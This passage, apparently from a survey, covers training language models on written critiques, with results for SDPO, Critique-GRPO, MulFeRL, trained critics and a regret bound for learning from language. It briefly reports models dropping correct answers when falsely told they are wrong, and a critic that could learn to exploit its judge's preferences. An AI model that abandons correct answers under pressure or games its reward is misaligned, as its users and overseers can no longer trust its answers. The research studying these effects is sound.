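Suppose the student gives "March" a probability of 0.8 and "May" 0.2 after "The meeting took place in". Given a critique that corrects the month to May, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The advantage is then $\log(0.05/0.8)\approx-2.8$ for "March" and $\log(0.95/0.2)\approx1.6$ for "May". The opening sentence is correct, so the teacher's probabilities for its tokens should be close to the student's, and their advantages should be close to 0.

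GRPO adjusts only the tokens the student wrote, while SDPO also raises the probability of "May", which never appeared in the student's summary. In a small example from the paper, a function lists the numbers from 1 to $n$. After the feedback "Don't include n", the teacher's probabilities changed mainly where the code sets the end of the range.

Computing the teacher's probabilities takes much less time than writing a new answer, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel. To save memory, SDPO compares only the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together.

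SDPO takes its guidance directly from the teacher, whereas RLTF checks each second answer with a separate reward. If a misleading comment persuaded the model that the meeting was in April, SDPO would train the student to write "April", but RLTF would give the April summary a low reward.

### How SDPO compares with GRPO

The main test of SDPO with written feedback used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests like those on coding websites. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs.

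SDPO's score was also higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but that comparison is uneven because Qwen3-8B had trained on these problems. It used half of their tests in training, and the final evaluation used all of them. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned to solve problems it had already seen. The comparison with GRPO is fairer, since both methods trained under the same conditions.

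The feedback often included more than error messages. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher saw that program too. A correct program is a demonstration, not verbal feedback. The researchers tested the two kinds of information separately in runs of 60 training steps:

| What the teacher saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
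| A successful program by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, with the student's original attempt repeated in the prompt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone gave no clear advantage over GRPO's 41.2%, though the number of training steps may have differed. They added almost 6 points when combined with successful programs. Repeating the original attempt in the prompt made the teacher more likely to stay close to it.

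Another version averaged SDPO's advantages over each program, so every token in a program received the same value. This still beat GRPO, but token-by-token advantages worked better. Both the extra information and its assignment to particular tokens therefore seem to have helped.

SDPO can also work without written feedback by using successful attempts alone. On science questions and a tool-use task, it averaged 70.2% after five hours of training, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. These averages cover five subjects and two models, and most of the difference comes from chemistry. In the other eight comparisons, SDPO led standard GRPO by an average of only about 0.4 points, and GRPO did better at biology with both models.

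SDPO works better when the model can make good use of feedback in its prompt. Its improvement over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A model that can't locate the error in its program, even with the error message in its prompt, is a poor teacher. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but slightly lowered the results of stronger models.

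The student and teacher share weights, so a mistake in one can affect the other. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually became unstable. Keeping the teacher's original weights gave 48.8%, and two versions that slowly moved the teacher's weights toward the student's gave 49.3% and 50.6%. The student's final accuracy was higher than the original teacher's, so the model could improve beyond what it had first achieved with feedback.

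Another experiment used SDPO to search for solutions to hard problems, one at a time. The model attempted a problem, received feedback and updated its weights before trying again. On problems where the original model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, SDPO was as likely to find a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward can't start learning until an attempt succeeds.

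### Using critiques only after complete failure

GRPO can already learn from a problem when some attempts succeed and others fail, so two methods use critiques only when every attempt fails.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins with a Qwen2.5-7B-Base model whose progress under ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled. The model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. When it received step-by-step critiques of its failed solutions, it corrected at least one solution for 55% of those problems.

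Critique-GRPO adds a few of the revised answers to the original group, choosing correct ones first. Suppose eight summaries all give the wrong month, "March", and one revision gives the correct month, "May". The mean reward of the nine is 1/9, so the revision has an advantage of about 0.89 and each original summary has an advantage of about −0.11. Without the revision, all the advantages would be 0. As in RLTF, training raises the probability of the correct revision given only the original prompt. Critique-GRPO also gives extra weight to tokens in the revision to which the model assigns low probability, since they may represent something it hasn't learned yet.

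Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen models improved by an average of 15.0% to 21.6% on eight reasoning tests. The lead over GRPO was smaller, about 4.5% with Qwen3-8B, so the larger figures presumably compare the trained models with weaker starting points. When the model wrote its own critiques, Critique-GRPO beat GRPO by 16.7 points on AIME 2024, or five of the 30 questions.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one piece of feedback for the whole group of eight attempts. If all eight fail, a critic summarises what went wrong and suggests how to fix it. The model then writes eight new answers with this feedback in a fixed slot at the start of its reasoning. If those all fail too, the model gets one more round.

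What happens next depends on the new answers:

- **Some are correct.** GRPO compares the correct and incorrect ones.
- **All are correct.** GRPO would have no signal, so training compares the new answers with the failed ones from the round before.
- **All are still wrong after the second round.** The model does not learn from that problem.

For the comparison between rounds, MulFeRL uses a loss similar to DPO's. If $y^+$ is a correct new answer, $y^-$ a failed earlier one, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ the inputs that produced them, the loss is

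$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tau\big[s_\theta(y^+;c^+)-s_\theta(y^-;c^-)-\gamma\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_\theta(y;c)$ is the average per-token difference between the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference model, $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin. DPO compares two answers to the same input, whereas in MulFeRL the input for the correct answer contains the feedback and the input for the failed answer may be the original question alone.

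Unlike Critique-GRPO and RLTF's self-distillation, MulFeRL therefore raises the probability of a correct revision only when the feedback is present. Its reported first answers still improved considerably, although Song and colleagues' puzzle results suggest that such training may do little for them. The comparison between rounds can help directly by making failed first answers less likely. The fixed slot may also help, because it stays in the same place when there is no feedback. Replacing the slot with ordinary prompting lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.0% to 20.7%, and removing the comparison between rounds lowered it to 19.7%.

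### A comparison by a competing team

Li and colleagues also retrained two models with most of these methods on 4,000 maths problems, using GPT-4o to write the feedback. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on eight maths, science and general reasoning tests, which the models took without feedback.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.16 | 50.34 |
| GRPO | 39.58 | 61.24 |
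| SDPO | 38.83 | 61.51 |
| RLTF, feedback modelling | 39.13 | 62.78 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.83 | 63.65 |
| MulFeRL | 46.26 | 68.36 |

SDPO and feedback modelling scored slightly below GRPO with the first model and slightly above it with the second. Critique-GRPO beat GRPO by 2 to 3 points, and MulFeRL beat it by about 7. The comparison did not include RLTF's self-distillation.

These results come from MulFeRL's designers, who had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. The comparison fixed the number of training steps but not the amount of computation, and MulFeRL used more computing time than the other reinforcement learning methods because it generates extra answers whenever a whole group fails. SDPO's best results came from programming, where error messages and successful programs were available, so its weaker results here don't contradict them. The results also suggest that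 feedback modelling's modest gains in maths may not carry over to other models.

Li and colleagues also raise a more general concern about self-distillation. A teacher that has seen feedback or a correct solution has less need to express doubt or check its work. A student trained to match it may lose those habits, although it still needs them when it has no feedback. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kim and colleagues on how self-distillation can damage reasoning.

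The SDPO paper reports a related change but treats it as an improvement. On science questions, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one example, GRPO's answer contained "Wait" 25 times and repeated the same calculation four times before reaching the wrong conclusion, while SDPO's shorter answer was correct. Removing such loops saves time, but on harder problems, pausing to reconsider might sometimes help the model find a mistake. Short answers to undergraduate science questions can't show whether SDPO preserves the useful pauses.

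## Does it matter who writes the feedback?

RLTF used a critic about 29 times the size of the learner, SDPO used error messages from programs, and one version of Critique-GRPO had the learner criticise itself. The source matters most when it affects the feedback's accuracy. In one long experiment, a few failures mistaken for successes were enough to ruin a small model. A larger critic doesn't always help, because the learner also has to be able to act on the feedback.

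### Four sources compared

| Source | Accuracy | Cost | Coverage | Independence from the learner's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Good on what they can check, but users may be polite, vague or uninformed | About three minutes per critique for ILF's annotators; chat users comment for free | Almost any task | High |
| A stronger model | Often good, though about 20% of the GPT-4o critiques checked by hand in the critique fine-tuning study contained inaccuracies | One model call | Almost any task | Partial, since models can share mistakes |
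| The model itself | Weakest on the errors it is prone to make | One model call | Almost any task | Low |
| The environment | Reliable on what it checks, but tests can miss bugs | Cheap to run once someone has built it | Only tasks with a runnable check | High |

Independent feedback matters because some errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge, and Tayal and colleagues point out that a model's own feedback cannot supply information it lacks. A program could compare the month in the library summary with the date in the minutes, but it would be much harder to write one that checks whether the summary is clear.

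Accurate feedback can still fail if the learner responds badly to it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models used tools and saw a record of each failed call with its error message. On the main test, seeing this record made all six more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, where the model could copy it. On a separate code-repair test, the error message itself pushed models slightly away from the faulty program.

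### One training loop with different judges

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) varied the source of the verdicts on a model's attempts while using the same training loop. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated shop. Each night, it was fine-tuned on the attempts a judge had accepted. The table shows average scores out of 100 on separate tasks after 14 days, with standard deviations across four or five runs.

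| Who judged the attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| The benchmark, using the true outcome | 63.2 ± 0.2 |
| A simulated user, whose verdict the software read without error | 41.6 ± 23.1 |
| The model itself | 27.0 ± 11.9 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's comment | 23.1 ± 17.0 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 ± 2.2 |

When the model judged itself, its average score was 55 after a week and then fell by about half. In a separate year-long experiment, models that saw the user's comment when judging themselves ended at an average of 5, below where they had started. The user never approved a failure, but approved at most seven attempts per run. The model learned well from these few examples in three runs and barely improved in two.

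The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because with every judge except the benchmark, the model also got a second try at rejected tasks, and successful retries became extra training data. The skill was also narrow, since the model mostly learned to complete a purchase, which it had done on only 19% of the test tasks before training.

Later runs used simulated users who behaved more naturally, and a separate frozen model, the reader, interpreted their reactions. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the reader had misclassified one to three polite goodbyes as approval. In one case, the user had written "thank you so much for trying to help me!" after the model being trained bought nothing. A third version of the reader, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the benchmark-judged runs for two weeks. Their scores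 then declined because clear verdicts were scarce.

Feedback from users who can't see the result can be wrong, even if it is read correctly. In customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the simulated customers could not check whether the agent had made the right changes in the database. The reader understood their reactions, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which a customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81).

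These experiments mainly test whether it matters who decides which attempts are worth copying. A comment's wording could affect that decision or serve as a hint for a retry, but the model did not learn to predict the comment.

### Casual comments and human critics

Luo and colleagues varied the style of the feedback given to their feedback-conditional policy (FCP). Average maths accuracy rose from 27.0% for the untrained model to 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with comments in the style of a casual user. A typical casual comment expressed uncertainty about the logic but said the final number was as expected.

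GPT-5-nano had the correct answer in its instructions and wrote both styles of feedback in a single response. The experiment therefore tests the effect of style, not of feedback from real users. A real user might overlook a mistake, object to a correct answer or want something the original request didn't mention. The result suggests that FCP can tolerate informal language, but it provides little evidence of how well FCP tolerates wrong feedback.

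Two experiments described earlier replaced human feedback with a model's. Text2Grad did about as well on summaries with either, while ILF did much worse on code with a model's critiques. In the ILF experiment, though, the model also wrote the refinements, so the critiques may not explain the whole difference. Neither experiment compared all four sources of feedback (humans, another model, the learner itself and the environment), so they don't show how the four rank.

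### Learning from real users

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained on follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between real people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified about 27% of the users' messages as requests for another attempt that included some feedback, and only 1.25% as expressions of praise or satisfaction.

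In one of their methods, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrites the unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite. A comparison model learned from rewrites produced without the feedback or the earlier answer. OpenAI's o3 judged each model's answers to held-out WildChat messages against ChatGPT's original answers:

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's answers |
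|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without user feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with user feedback | 52.0% |

About 14 of the 20 points gained did not require the users' feedback, and the other six may come partly from seeing the earlier answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which is unrelated to these users, feedback added only half a point to the length-controlled win rate.

Filtering made a much larger difference. Real people wrote the feedback, but Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that were worse than the original. They report that training improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with filtering and by only 2.5 without it.

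*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to similar data. The teacher is given the user's next message and recomputes the probability of every token in the answer before it. If someone asks for a more formal email, informal words such as "Hey" become less probable. If the user changes the subject, the teacher's probabilities stay almost the same, so the model learns almost nothing from the message.

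Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3% to 51.9% and its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose to 50.7% and the score on hard prompts fell to 13.4. Selection helped here too, but training on unselected conversations did little harm.

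The two studies show that users' comments can be useful feedback, but not that they are better than a model's, because the main experiments don't compare the two on the same answers. Feedback from untrusted sources can also manipulate a model, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone cannot distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

### Training a critic

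Developers can also train a model to write better feedback. In RL4F, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a small critic whose reward depended on how well GPT-3 revised its output in response to the critique. GPT-3 was more than 200 times larger than the critic, and its weights stayed fixed. That same year, Meta trained Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter critic, on online community discussions and human annotations.

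OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024) to find bugs in code using reinforcement learning from human preferences. Evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs.

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained a model to criticise its own failures without any larger model:

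1. The model attempts a task and a program checks the answer. If it is correct, the process stops.
2. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in its input.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the reflection. The advantage of every other token is set to zero, including those of the correct answer.

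One task was Countdown, in which a model might have to make 76 from the numbers 4, 73, 4 and 23. One solution is (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. If a model left out a number and then wrote the reflection "Use every number exactly once", it would earn a reward for that reflection only if its next equation was correct. The other task was to choose a software function and fill in its parameters.

The table shows results before and after training, in per cent. The last column is the share of failed first attempts that the second attempt corrected, calculated from the accuracies.

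| Model and task | First attempt | After a reflection | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, function calling | 66.4 → 72.2 | 69.4 → 77.3 | 9 → 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calling | 64.9 → 68.7 | 70.9 → 74.9 | 17 → 20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0 → 34.9 | 10.2 → 45.0 | 4 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7 → 41.6 | 38.0 → 50.3 | 9 → 15 |

Across the trained models, accuracy after a reflection rose by an average of 9.0 points on function calling and 16.0 on Countdown. Much of the improvement appeared in the first attempt, although training never rewarded answers directly. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' general reasoning. But they did not train a comparison model by rewarding correct answers, so ordinary GRPO might have done as well or better. The method also needs a reliable checker. Llama-3.2-3B failed to learn self-correction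 on function calling.

A critique that helps one model may not help another. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks by changing either the critic or the model that revised the text. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the revisions hardly improved. Larger revising models produced clearly better revisions from the same critiques.

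They therefore trained the critic and the writer together. For each draft, the critic writes several critiques and the writer produces a revision from each one. A judge scores the whole exchange from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed the critique and whether that weakness improved. They use these scores to train the critic with GRPO, then use DPO to train the writer to prefer successful revisions to its original drafts. The cycle repeats so that the critic can adapt to the writer's new weaknesses.

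Kim and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on these scores outperformed an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters, and that training the critic and writer together worked better still. Joint training raised a Qwen3-8B writer's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72. A language model produced the scores used to train the critic, so the critic could still learn to exploit that model's preferences.

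Trained critics can also look accurate because of which critiques researchers choose to check. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that 96.2% of 600 critiques correctly judged the original answer. But all 600 had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the figure doesn't show how often the critic objects to correct answers.

### When the critique is wrong

Models often abandon correct answers when told they are wrong. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told chemistry models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned between 22% and 32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their wrong ones. The message lowered accuracy most after preference optimisation, by about 9 points.

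Newer and larger models are also vulnerable. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 Turbo both abandoned about 30% of their correct answers when told only "incorrect", with no explanation. They abandoned none when a model without the answer key wrote them a critique that gave no verdict. GPT-4 Turbo also kept most of its wrong answers in that condition, so part of this apparent safety came from ignoring the critique.

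A false explanation can be more harmful than a bare objection. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) measured this on questions where a model was close to changing its mind:

| What the model saw | Correct answers lost after wrong advice alone | Correct answers lost after wrong advice with a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the advice | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Its own correct reasoning and answer as well | 1.9% | 20.5% |

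Keeping the model's own reasoning in view protected it from mistaken critiques, but also made its wrong answers harder to correct. In that condition, correct advice fixed 23.3% of wrong answers when it came without an explanation and 71.4% when it came with a true one. A reason the model can follow therefore makes a critique useful, but it also makes a mistaken critique more persuasive.

These rates determine how accurate a critic has to be. Suppose a share $a$ of first answers is right, and the critic objects to a share $h$ of the wrong answers and a share $q$ of the right ones. If an objection fixes a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$, accuracy changes by

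$$\Delta=(1-a)\,h f-a\,q s$$

If $a=0.8$, $f=0.7$ and $s=0.2$ (the last two are close to the figures for explained advice above), a critic that objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones raises accuracy by 8.4 − 1.6 = 6.8 points. A critic that objects to everything lowers accuracy by 2 points, even though its objections fix 70% of wrong answers and spoil only 20% of right ones.

Making a model more stubborn is only a partial solution. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure, such as "are you sure?", from messages that contain new evidence. A model should resist pressure and respond to evidence, but training it to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. For example, "The meeting was in May" is only an assertion, while "The heading of the minutes says 12 May" gives the model something to check.

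### Better feedback or knowledge from a larger model?

When a stronger critic improves a learner, it may be because the critic is better at finding and explaining mistakes, or because it passes on knowledge the learner lacks. A comment such as "Check your assumption in step 3" mainly directs the learner's attention, while "Step 3 should give 12" supplies part of the solution. Some critiques in the RLTF experiments gave away solutions in this way.

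Some evidence suggests that copied knowledge isn't the whole explanation. In the critique fine-tuning study, GPT-4o's critiques helped the learner more than GPT-4o's answers did, but detailed critiques can also contain worked steps, so the learner may still have copied knowledge from them. The learner in Reflect, Retry, Reward improved without a larger model, although a program signaled when it had failed.

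A direct test would train copies of one learner on the same problems, with the same method and amount of computation for the first three conditions:

1. **Full critiques from a large model.**
2. **The same critiques with answers and corrected steps removed**, leaving only where each error is and what kind of error it is.
3. **Critiques from a model the size of the learner**, which has an answer key to make its verdicts accurate but may not reveal the answers.
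4. **The large model's own solutions**, used for supervised fine-tuning without critiques.

If the second and third conditions kept most of the gain from the first, better feedback would be the more likely explanation. If they lost most of it while the fourth matched the first, the learner would probably be absorbing the larger model's knowledge. The experiment should also include problems that the larger model can check but not solve, such as puzzles with easily verified solutions, because any improvement on those could not come from copying its solutions.

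## Does the wording teach more than a score would?

A written critique can contain far more information than a score. In most experiments, more informative feedback teaches a model more. But these experiments usually change the information along with the wording, and a set of numbers could carry some of the same information.

### What a single number leaves out

Luo and colleagues compare two critiques, one of a correct but repetitive answer and one of a concise answer full of typos. A judge might give both answers 0.8, although the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading. If the average reward in each group is 0.6, GRPO gives both answers an advantage of 0.2 and makes every token in them more probable, including the redundant sentences and the typos.

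Luo and colleagues also object that some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. But a vague comment is a weak signal even when it is kept as text, because the feedback-conditional policy (FCP) learns little from a comment that good and bad answers receive equally often.

Their other objection is that when a model trains on several kinds of task at once, rewards from different tasks may not be comparable, because praise is easier to earn on simple maths than on difficult programming. GRPO already removes part of this imbalance by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

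### Guessing a four-digit code

Suppose a learner has to find a code between 0000 and 9999. If it hears only "right" or "wrong", it may need 10,000 guesses. If someone marks each digit as right or wrong, ten guesses are enough. The learner guesses 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, and notes which positions are right each time. Any position that was never right must hold a 9, so the learner knows the full code by its tenth guess.

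The table adds two other kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after each guess | Guesses that are always enough |
|---|---|
| Whether the code is right | 10,000 |
| How many digits are right | 34 |
| Which digits are right | 10 |
| The code itself | 2 |

If the learner is told only how many digits are correct, it can start at 0000 and change one digit at a time. The count rises when the new digit is right and falls when the old digit was right. Finding each digit takes at most eight more guesses, and entering the finished code may take one more, so the learner needs at most 34 guesses in total.

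The amount of information explains the difference. If an event has probability $p$, learning whether it happened provides on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so a verdict on it provides about 0.0015 bits. Each digit has a 1 in 10 chance, so four separate marks provide about 1.9 bits. Identifying the code takes about 13.3.

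But a single number between 0 and 4 cuts the guesses from 10,000 to 34, and the marks on the digits are just four numbers. The example therefore shows the value of more informative feedback, which doesn't have to be verbal.

Several scores could also distinguish the two critiques that became 0.8. The redundant answer might get 0.4 for brevity and 1.0 for correctness and spelling, while the other gets 0.4 for spelling and 1.0 for correctness and brevity. Fine-Grained RLHF uses separate reward models similarly. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, whereas a critic can describe a fault that nobody anticipated and explain how to fix it. A low score for accuracy could show that the library summary has a factual error, but not that "March" should be "May".

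### True, relevant and understood

The extra words in verbal feedback help only if they are true. If someone marked a correct digit as wrong, the learner might rule it out and never find the code. Tayal and colleagues warn that training on whole critiques can teach a model to follow them even when they are incorrect.

Feedback also has to be relevant, and a model's critique can be fluent without covering what the teacher considers most important. *SEFORA* (2026) compares language models' comments on student essays with those of the students' instructors. The strongest GPT model had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, so most of its comments didn't match an instructor's and it missed most of the points the instructors raised. Some of the unmatched comments may still have been valid.

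Finally, the learner has to understand the feedback well enough to act on it. In the experiments with reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), critiques did not help the untrained Llama model solve more Binary Matrix or Shortest Path puzzles, even though some critiques contained most of the answer.

### A theory of learning from language

Xu and colleagues set out conditions under which a learner can succeed from language feedback alone. At each step $t$, the learner chooses an action $a_t$, such as a complete solution to a problem, and reads feedback $o_t$. The action also has a reward $r^*(a_t)$ between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. Success means keeping the regret low, which is the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time:

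$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\max_a r^*(a)-\mathbb{E}[r^*(a_t)]\Big)$$

The learner reasons about hypotheses. A hypothesis $\eta$ describes the task and determines the reward and feedback for every action. In the guessing game, each possible code is a hypothesis. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe a user's tastes.

The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and the learner can work out what reward each hypothesis implies for an action.
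- The learner can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. A function $\ell(a,o,\eta)$, called the hypothesis verifier, returns 0 if it is and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest average penalty, or ties for it. Random errors are acceptable, but errors that consistently favour a false hypothesis are not.

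If the learner guesses 1234 and is told "Only the second digit is right", the verifier rejects every code that doesn't fit this feedback. This leaves 9 × 1 × 9 × 9 = 729 possibilities, while "wrong" would leave 9,999.

### Measuring how much feedback teaches

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem with the transfer eluder dimension. It builds on the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. The definition asks whether feedback on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ settles the reward of a new action $a$ to within $\varepsilon$. It does if every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ that satisfies

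$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\varepsilon^2$$

also satisfies $|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\varepsilon$. Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the distribution of feedback on $a_i$ if $\eta'$ is true, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis gets on that feedback. The sum is small when $\eta$ fits the feedback almost as well as the best hypothesis. In other words, two hypotheses that the feedback can't tell apart must predict nearly the same reward for $a$.

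The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions never determines the reward of the next one. (The definition allows any tolerance of at least $\varepsilon$.) A low dimension means each piece of feedback reveals a lot about the rewards. In the search for a hidden sequence of steps, the dimension does not depend on the length of the hidden sequence if the feedback gives the full solution. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite.

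Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from language is no harder than learning from rewards if the feedback is "discriminative". Feedback is discriminative if the verifier can use it to tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. A critique that includes an accurate score meets this condition if the learner can read the score, but a comment on the summary's typeface does not.

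### The HELiX algorithm and its guarantee

Their algorithm, HELiX, repeats these steps:

1. It discards hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far clearly worse than the best one does.
2. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

In the guessing game, HELiX would keep trying codes that fit all the marks so far, until only one was left. Under the three assumptions, its regret after $T$ steps is at most on the order of

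$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses, and $d$ is the transfer eluder dimension. Dividing by $T$ shows that the bound on the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. If the verifier's penalty is a squared error, the bound improves to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, and four times as many steps are enough.

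The guarantee applies to the exact algorithm. To run HELiX in practice, Xu and colleagues had a language model write several hypotheses, propose an action for each and score every action under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this version earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than a baseline that considered one hypothesis at a time. Both agents received the same feedback, so the comparison tests HELiX's way of exploring and doesn't show whether words teach more than scores.

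### How far the assumptions hold for real critiques

Xu and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as a judge could work out the reward for an action under a hypothesis. They acknowledge that models may score actions unfairly, or fail to propose hypotheses that are both varied and faithful to past feedback. In the second case, the true hypothesis could be missing from the start. For example, a user might dislike a summary because it names a colleague, and the model might never consider that reason.

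Hypotheses are easy to check against marked digits but harder to check against ordinary comments. "This could be tighter" might refer to the length, the argument or the layout. A cautious verifier would accept all three readings and gain little information, while an overconfident one might rule out the right reading.

Unbiased feedback may be the hardest condition to meet. The simulated customers in the τ²-bench experiment often thanked an agent that had failed. A verifier that treats thanks as proof of success would consistently favour the wrong hypothesis. One that allows for politeness would avoid this error, but the thanks would then carry almost no information about success. Xu and colleagues extend their results to small errors in the verifier, but not to a strong and consistent bias.

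The theory also covers only a learner that reads feedback in its context. It doesn't describe how training on critiques changes a model's weights, so it offers no guarantee for FCP, RLTF or Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

The transfer eluder dimension can also overstate a problem's difficulty. If the feedback reveals the best action but the other actions' rewards are arbitrary, the dimension is infinite. HELiX still solves the problem in one step after that feedback, because it can choose the best action without the other rewards.

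### Replacing a critique with "incorrect"

Song and colleagues tested the value of critiques in RLTF by replacing each one with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". They ran the test with RLTF's self-distillation and with two-answer GRPO, on Knights and Knaves puzzles and maths problems. Full critiques generally led to higher accuracy with both methods, on both first and revised answers.

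The exception was first answers on Knights and Knaves after two-answer GRPO, where the two kinds of feedback made little difference. Song and colleagues explain that what the model learns from feedback under two-answer GRPO doesn't transfer to its first answers, so a better critique has little effect on them. It does transfer with self-distillation, and there the critiques clearly helped.

The experiment shows that the content of the critiques mattered. It doesn't show whether the effect came from explanations of mistakes or from partial solutions, because the critic was a much larger model that sometimes supplied parts of the answer. It also doesn't test whether verbal feedback teaches more than a score, because both versions of the feedback were in words and differed in how much information they contained.

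### Specific, generic and no feedback

Madaan and colleagues varied the feedback in Self-Refine, where a model comments on its own draft. Specific feedback on a program might be "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", while the generic version would be "Improve the efficiency of the code". In a third condition, the model revised its draft without any feedback. The table shows the scores for the final versions:

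| Task | Specific | Generic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing an acronym | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback worked best on every task, but its lead over generic feedback was large only for sentiment. On code, the model improved 23.9% of programs without any revision. Revising without feedback raised this to 24.8%, generic feedback to 26.0% and specific feedback to 27.5%. These differences are small, and each task was tested with only one model.

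The model wrote the specific comments itself, so they contained no outside information. They may have helped by making it work out what was wrong before rewriting. If so, a written diagnosis can help a model use what it already knows, an advantage the code-guessing example leaves out. But no condition gave the model only a score, so the experiment can't show whether a score would have worked as well.

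### Error messages and successful programs

Besides SDPO's effect on the student, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* measured how well the teacher, the copy of the model that sees the feedback, could solve the programming problems before training:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 39.9% |
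| A successful program | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |

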